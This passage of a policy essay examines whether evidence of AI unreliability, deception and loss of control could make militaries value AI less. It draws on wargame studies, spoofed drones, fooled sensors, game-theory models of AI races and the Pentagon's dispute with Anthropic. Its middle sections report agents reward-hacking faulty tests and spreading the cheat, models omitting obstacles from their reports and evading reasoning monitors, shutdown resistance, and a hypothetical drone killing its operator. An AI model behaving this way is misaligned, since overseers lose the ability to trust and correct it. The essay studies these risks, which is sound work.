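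The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and his colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and the five answers all matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. An official who asked only once would not know whether the advice reflected the situation, the name of the country or chance.

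These experiments are good evidence that language models can give dangerous and unstable advice, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in a real crisis. Payne's fictional leaders won by gaining territory or knocking out their rival, and nobody died when they used a nuclear weapon. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions. By December 2026, newer models had replaced nearly all the models tested.

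### Capture and deception

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 spy drone that had come down almost intact on its territory. An Iranian engineer said that specialists had cut the drone's link to its operators and fed it false navigation signals so that it landed where they wanted. American officials blamed a malfunction. Either way, the United States lost secret technology to an adversary. The drone followed instructions and did not choose targets, so the case shows only that an enemy can obtain an uncrewed aircraft.

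Tests have shown more directly that people can fool AI. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes one in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had marines walk around a system for six days to train it to detect people. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, because it had learned to recognise only walking marines.

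A human sentry would have caught all of them. Ordinary accident rates are a poor guide to this kind of failure, because an enemy who finds a trick that works will reuse it against every copy of the same software.

### The drone that killed its operator

The best-known story about losing control of an AI weapon describes a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference at the Royal Aeronautical Society in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes forbade an attack. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

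Newspapers reported the story as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke". He had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore an informed officer's forecast, not evidence that a drone has behaved this way. The behavior he described resembles what AI researchers often see when systems earn a high score by means their designers did not intend.

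The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treated loss of control as a possible future danger. It concluded that existing systems could not cause it, although they were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without supervision. Experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. Models have advanced so much since the report appeared in February 2026 that its judgement about existing systems has quickly become dated.

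Later tests show more clearly how systems disobey. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave more than 20,000 agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test.

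One OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. When its copies worked in teams and could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

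Some of Vaid's other results are more reassuring. Warnings from honest agents kept the cheating rate in the networks to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the high rates show how easily cheating spreads but don't measure how often it begins.

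In November 2026, OpenAI published mixed results from its own tests of its newest models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

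Researchers have also found that some models resist shutdown or human oversight in certain tests. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, unwanted behaviour has spread through a group of OpenAI's agents in a real, non-military incident, although it is not yet clear how strongly it spread.

The tests are good evidence that AI systems sometimes disobey, but much weaker evidence that operators would be unable to stop them, because the researchers could end any experiment at any time. The finding that systems evaded a monitor comes closest to showing this, because operators cannot correct behavior they do not notice.

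### How far office tests carry over to weapons

The findings apply most directly to headquarters, where officers use much the same models as civilian offices do. A planning assistant that leaves out an obstacle could mislead a commander about whether a unit has fuel or a bridge is standing. Agents that write military software could pass on a cheat, as Vaid's agents did. Such failures could kill people, but someone would usually have a chance to catch them first.

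These findings apply less well to drones and missiles. Many of these weapons run on smaller programs that recognise images or steer, and that do not read their teammates' work or reason about how someone will grade them. The Patriot shootings and the marines under the box are better guides to how such programs fail. That could change if armed forces put language models in charge of groups of drones. Suppose a group received credit for every target that an automatic camera recorded as destroyed. If one drone found that the camera counted burning decoys, the others might learn to hit decoys too. Vaid's results make this conceivable, but nobody has published such a test with weapons.

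Tests of any kind have trouble ruling out rare failures. Suppose a system goes through n trials without a mistake. The highest failure rate q that is still reasonably consistent with this record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, satisfies

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without an error cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a system would make about 120 mistakes in 41,000 encounters with friendly aircraft, the number Patriot had in Iraq. To show that it would make no more than two mistakes in that many encounters, testers would need some 60,000 trials without an error, under conditions resembling the real war. Few weapons programmes could run that many trials except in simulation.

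If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a clean test record is weak evidence of how it will behave in the field, however many trials there are. Military conditions could also limit the harm, because armed forces can restrict what a system has access to, limit where it operates and cut off its power or ammunition. An office assistant connected to the internet has fewer such barriers. The tests therefore give reasons to expect some disobedience from military agents, but no usable estimate of how much harm it would do.

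### Rules for autonomous weapons and nuclear decisions

The Pentagon has had rules about such failures since 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. The directive, revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, but senior officials must approve most of them twice, before development and before use in the field. Testers must show that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

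The directive covers friendly fire, deception and loss of control. It lists jamming, false signals and cyberattacks among the causes of failure, and requires that operators be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But it exempts from the senior review some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. These weapons do much the same job as Patriot, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon with the clearest record of killing its own side.

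Governments have been willing to promise more about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some form of this commitment. They give up little by making it, because no government has announced a wish to hand the decision to a machine. The commitment also doesn't address Jensen and his colleagues' worry that models will shape the assessments and options that reach the person who decides.

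Chinese officers and defence scholars have written frankly about unreliable AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of their journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many writers doubted that China's forces had good enough data, sensors and networks, and some feared that officers could not trust systems whose reasoning nobody could explain or that an enemy could deceive. Most wanted to solve these problems so that China could use AI in war, and few saw them as reasons to forgo it. Journal articles are an uncertain guide to what commanders believe, though these writers, addressing colleagues, had less reason to exaggerate than Soviet spokesmen addressing Americans.

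### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The sharpest argument about reliability has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic's large models were the first to run on classified military networks, but the company would not let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that the Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use. After months of negotiation failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, which shut it out of military contracts.

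According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic explained its position on autonomous weapons by saying that AI was not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. Hegseth and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

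Anthropic and the Pentagon both worried that an AI system would fail the soldiers who relied on it. Anthropic feared that the system would attack the wrong target, so the company insisted on keeping a person in charge. The Pentagon feared that the system would refuse to attack the right target, since a model that obeys its maker's restrictions is partly outside a commander's control. It therefore demanded fewer limits on the system.

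The ban has not been easy to carry out. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that the military was reportedly relying more on OpenAI's models but still struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems. They said it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. A military that depends this much on a model may find it hard to stop using it, even for safety reasons.

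### A command for autonomous warfare

Five days after the appeals court's ruling, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November by Owen West and Max Strasiser, the officials in charge of setting up the command, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January.

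West and Strasiser described the mission as rapidly building affordable uncrewed forces, delivering "persistent combat power" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. The passages Vincent quotes do not mention reliability or human control. This is only slight evidence of the Pentagon's priorities, because one would not expect safety rules in a one-page memo about deadlines. Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, pointed out that the command would not be starting from scratch.

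Congress has to pass a law to create the new command. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress did not, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had.

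## Whether such evidence could lower the perceived military value of AI

Armed forces have responded to evidence that AI is unreliable with tests, rules and repairs, while buying more AI. Some researchers argue that the most powerful AI would be different, because a state that lost control of it would be ruined along with its enemies. Most of them are writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, which nobody has built. A government could accept their argument and still buy less capable systems, such as drones that recognise tanks.

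### Why a race might defeat itself

People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted both assumptions for the sake of argument and asked what else would follow.

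An AI that could defeat any military would be a mortal threat to its own country if it escaped control. The rapid progress needed to gain such an advantage also makes escape more likely. A state could pull far ahead only if its AI improved very fast, because slow progress would give rivals time to copy the project or attack it. Fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. A race makes this worse by drawing people and money away from safety work. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argued that anyone who believes AI could give a decisive military advantage should take the danger of losing control of it just as seriously.

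They also warned that a rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished, and that even a superintelligence under full control might give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home. But an attack depends on the enemy, and some leaders would welcome the extra power, so only loss of control would make superintelligence a self-destructive weapon in the strict sense.

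A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence could still race to build one, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that their superintelligence would escape, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, building one is the safer choice. Katzke and Futerman argued that both countries would do better to hold back together, which requires each to trust the other.

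Fear of losing control can even become an argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to make its AI safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, objected that he seemed to assume that China would not attack first and that Washington would prioritize safety. They thought the Trump administration had shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

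### Restraint through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected that if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would restrain it through sabotage, ranging from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and thought that the leading AI powers were already in this position because such AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

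If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a bid for dominance is worth less because it would probably fail. But a state making the bid could reduce the risk of sabotage by hiding or defending its data centres. Fear of sabotage, like fear of retaliation, may therefore lead a government to spend more. They also advised states to strengthen their armed forces with AI.

Rendall and colleagues doubted that the threat was strong enough. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and they found it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. They did not rule out such a war, since the United States had risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

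Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect fear of losing control to be enough by itself. They recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

### Better engineering

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks evidence of danger should change how people build AI more than whether they build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, and thought developers could make the risks very small with the right choices.

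Armed forces have usually taken the same view of their own accidents, as the American army did after the Patriot shootings. This approach works well for faults that appear early and do limited damage, because engineers can then fix the system. It is less reassuring when a fault first appears in a system that is too capable to correct.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and complained that Amodei asserted it more than he argued for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that good engineering would need many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and that this was far longer than the American lead over China. On this view, the engineers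 could not succeed unless the two governments first agreed to slow down.

### Whether the danger is overstated

Other analysts think both the power and the danger of advanced AI may be exaggerated. One is the political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argued that AI would not provide a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test such a system under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its computers from outside networks. He was more worried that AI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

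Fearon also asked how anyone could usefully define superintelligence if people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answered that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They cited a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Such surveys are weak evidence about what a future technology will do, but they show that the worry is common among people who build AI.

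Doubts like Fearon's could lower the perceived value of AI more directly than fear does. If superintelligence cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, the benefit of building it first is smaller, and a smaller risk is enough to outweigh it. An official who thinks AI is overrated may therefore be easier to persuade not to race than one who finds it terrifying and decisive.

A defence ministry also has to weigh loss of control against other dangers that call for different responses. Jim Mitre of RAND described this problem to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper of the same name that he had written with Joel Predd. The five problems they saw in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, were sudden "wonder weapons", broad shifts in national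 power, help for amateurs in making weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and instability. The first two are reasons for a ministry to hurry, but the fourth is a reason to slow down. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a summary of a talk he gave, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse.

RAND researchers later looked for ways to manage these conflicts. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) aimed to turn a polarised argument into concrete strategies, including a security system that would keep competing powers stable. In July, RAND (2026) warned that damaging AI incidents might become a lasting feature of life. The value of AI would then depend on how far its benefits exceeded the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. This is the most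 practical way to think about military value, but it treats failures as routine losses, which seldom lead governments to abandon a programme that is beneficial overall.

### Two states and a shared risk

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows when fear of losing control would be enough to stop a state from deploying a powerful military AI. Two states each decide whether to deploy one. If either loses control of its AI, both states lose 1,000. The chance of this is 5 per cent if one state deploys and 7 per cent if both do, so each state's expected loss is 50 or 70. A state that deploys alone gains an edge worth 30, and the other loses 30 by falling behind. If both deploy, neither gains an edge. The table gives one state's expected result.

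| | Rival abstains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −30 − 50 = −80 |
| Deploy | 30 − 50 = −20 | −70 |

Deploying first is a bad choice because it risks 50 to gain 30. But once the rival has deployed, matching it adds only 20 to the expected loss and avoids losing 30 by lagging behind. Each state therefore wants to do whatever the other does, which game theorists call a trust dilemma.

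Let q be the probability that the rival will abstain. Abstaining is better when

−80(1 − q) > −20q − 70(1 − q), so q > 1/3

Holding back is the better choice for a state only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will do the same. Katzke and Futerman used a similar game, with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, the chance needs to exceed only one in nine. They concluded that inspections would not have to be perfect.

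If the value of the edge rises to 60, deploying first gains 60 and risks 50, so a state now does better to deploy even if it fully trusts its rival to abstain. It also does better to deploy if its rival deploys. Both states therefore deploy and expect to lose 70 each, though both would be safer if they abstained.

New evidence could change these decisions. Suppose research showed the chance of disaster to be 10 per cent if one state deployed and 14 per cent if both did. Deploying first would then carry an expected loss of 100, and matching a rival would add 40. With an edge of 30, neither state would deploy whatever the other did. With an edge of 60, they would be back in a trust dilemma. But both would have to believe the research. A sceptical rival would deploy anyway, and the state that believed it would then deploy too, accepting an extra expected loss of 40 to avoid losing 60 by lagging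 behind.

To discourage a state from deploying AI, evidence also has to concern the risk that the state's own deployment would add. Suppose researchers found that one deployed system carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster and two carry 22 per cent. The total danger would be far greater than in the original example, but matching a rival would still add only two percentage points. A state whose rival had already deployed would have no new reason to hold back.

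A partial repair can also backfire. If engineers halved the original chances to 2.5 and 3.5 per cent, deploying first would carry an expected loss of only 25 for an advantage worth 30, so both states would deploy and each would expect to lose 35. That is less than the 70 each would have expected to lose in a race at the original chances, but more than the zero they could have had by trusting each other not to deploy.

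Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model in which two states either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that wins the race has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. They measured the harm from losing control in multiples of the value of a safe victory. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states and shows how large that harm must be before a state prefers to pause.

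| Case | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize for winning, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Which of the two figures in each row applies depends on trust. Uncertainty about the technology favours restraint here, because a state that cuts corners on safety is less sure of winning. In the 1980s the Pentagon used uncertainty about smoke as a reason not to change its plans, but that uncertainty was about the harm rather than about what a state could gain.

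If one state is well ahead, the model gives a less hopeful result. The leader may prefer to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind sees racing as its only chance. Roussel and colleagues called this case "subversion".

Roussel and colleagues argued that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence gives little information about defence ministries. It also includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They acknowledged that leaders who face an election every few years may not act in their country's long-term interests.

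American officials may also trust China too little. Rendall and colleagues found no clear sign that China was racing to superintelligence, and pointed out that the US government itself had allowed Nvidia to sell China some advanced chips. They warned that talk of a race could still push China into one.

Work on superintelligence would be the easiest for a rival to monitor if, as Katzke and Futerman expected, it needed huge data centres that outsiders could see. Rendall and colleagues, however, thought that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Ordinary military AI is already harder to inspect because much of it looks like civilian software. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that would make military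 systems recognisable.

### How AI differs from nuclear winter

Nuclear winter research did little to lower the perceived value of nuclear weapons. AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make it easier or harder to change militaries' minds.

| | Nuclear winter | Military AI | A fall in perceived value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test the harm? | Only in parts, with small fires and climate models | Small failures, often and cheaply; a global loss of control, no | Likelier |
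| Is limited use safe? | Probably, below an unknown number of burning cities | For most systems; perhaps not for the most capable | Less likely for most AI |
| Can engineers repair the fault? | No, though planners can change targets and yields | Often | Less likely |
| Does the harm spare the rival? | No | Friendly fire does; a global loss of control would not | Likelier for local failures |
| Who controls the evidence? | Mostly scientists outside the armed forces | Mostly developers and armed forces | Less likely |

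Testing matters because officers trust what they have seen. The Pentagon could not burn a city to measure the soot, but it can test an AI in repeated exercises and count its mistakes. Engineers can also use the results to fix the weapon, so testing may improve its reputation in the long run.

A defence ministry could limit its use of AI and still keep nearly all its systems, because the danger depends less on how many it has than on what each one can do and access. A thousand drones that only steer and recognise vehicles are unlikely to escape control, but a single very capable agent might copy itself across the internet. A ministry worried about this could give up the agent and keep the drones, much as strategists in the 1980s proposed smaller warheads and less flammable targets.

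The biggest obstacle to militaries changing their minds about AI is probably that its faults can be repaired. Soot blocks sunlight no matter how well officers do their jobs, but an AI developer can always promise that the next version will work properly. Because this is often true, militaries can treat each failure as a reason to pay for an upgrade.

If a failure would harm only the state that deployed the system, that state can decide to abstain on its own. In the two-state example, matching a rival added only 20 because the rival had already created most of the shared risk. If each system endangered only its owner, deploying would add 50 whatever the rival did, and a state that valued the edge at 30 would abstain without needing to trust the rival. Friendly fire and bad advice to a commander are harms of this kind, so these smaller failures could persuade a single ministry most easily.

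The strongest evidence about military AI comes from systems that companies own or armed forces keep secret. Both have reasons to hide their failures, which makes the evidence less likely to change minds. Even an honest officer would hesitate to publish ways to fool a weapon. By contrast, outsiders could check the nuclear winter calculations with their own models.

Nuclear weapons can remain useful as a threat even if firing them would be suicidal, but armed forces mostly buy AI to use it, for finding targets, planning operations and flying drones. A planning assistant that regularly misleads its own commanders has little value as a threat to make up for that flaw.

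Evidence about AI weapons may also have more effect because it would come earlier. Nuclear winter research arrived when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads and large organisations that depended on them. Many AI weapons are still proposals, and the Pentagon's rules require testers to show that the weapons work before commanders use them, so uncertainty can be a reason not to buy them. This advantage shrinks as armed forces build commands, budgets and careers around AI.

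### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the autumn of 2026, a developer held back a powerful AI because of its possible dangers. Amodei (2026) had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, Amodei wrote the essay because OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

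In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

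Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's commitments, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve its successors. Amodei also wants a law that would make such waits longer.

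| Measure | Median delay, according to Lifland |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if kept up while AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, under the same condition | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures come from a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland stressed how uncertain the longer estimates were. Still, the comparison suggests that limiting what companies do with a finished AI model gains more time than delaying the start of the next one.

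The delay was a real but modest act of restraint. Anthropic gave something up because of a danger that had not yet occurred, which the Pentagon never did over nuclear winter. But Anthropic postponed the model to build it better. Amodei still considered it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

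Outsiders also cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on other work anyway. The technology critic David Karpf had already argued against relying on the company's conscience. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest could not be aligned, and noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. Anthropic had said, in a remark Downes quotes second-hand, that a pause by one company would only change who was in front.

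The delay gives a defence ministry evidence of what one developer believes. No armed force lost a system because of it, and a ministry that wanted a more reliable and better-protected model could welcome the delay.

### What might persuade a defence ministry

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Open letters, polls and forecasts are therefore unlikely to change many minds in a defence ministry. Warnings from developers may not be much more persuasive, since officials can dismiss them as political, as Hegseth did with Anthropic's. RAND has tried to give officials a substitute for experience, with exercises that simulate a meeting of the president's top security advisers during an AI crisis. Such exercises can make a danger vivid, but sceptics can still attribute the outcome to how the scenario was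 written.

Results from a ministry's own trials would be harder to dismiss, especially if they counted benefits and losses together. Suppose an air-defence unit with AI saves ten aircraft that an older system would have lost, but shoots down two friendly ones. Commanders would keep it and ask for a repair. They would have reason to give it up only if friendly losses exceeded ten and remained that high after repairs. A useful trial would run the same missions with and without the AI, against opponents free to deceive it, and repeat them after each repair. One shocking accident usually leads to an upgrade. If the same accident recurred after three upgrades, officers might conclude that the whole approach was at fault.

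The most persuasive warning about loss of control would be a trend. Suppose a ministry's testers could shut down one generation of agents in every trial, the next in 99 trials out of 100, and the one after that in 90. Officers could expect later generations to be even harder to shut down, without waiting for a disaster. They would also learn how much their own system added to the danger, which a state needs to know when deciding whether to match a rival.

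Evidence from a rival would help with trust. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials might suspect that a report over such a line was a trick to slow them down. They would find it more believable if the rival also withdrew the system from its forces, because the rival would be giving something up.

Even good evidence can fail to reach the people who decide. The Soviet General Staff, for example, suppressed its own studies. Amodei wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the same access to AI companies that employees have. If outside evaluators had similar access to military trials and reported to the minister or a legislature, programme managers would find it harder to hide bad results.

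A defence ministry would be most willing to give up an AI weapon that it could not recall and did not much want. Cyberwarfare agents that copy themselves from network to network are a plausible example. They could spread back into their owner's systems, nobody could be sure of deleting every copy, and human hackers can already do some of the same work. The United States was in a similar position when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. Drones would be much harder to give up, because armed forces already rely on them in battle.
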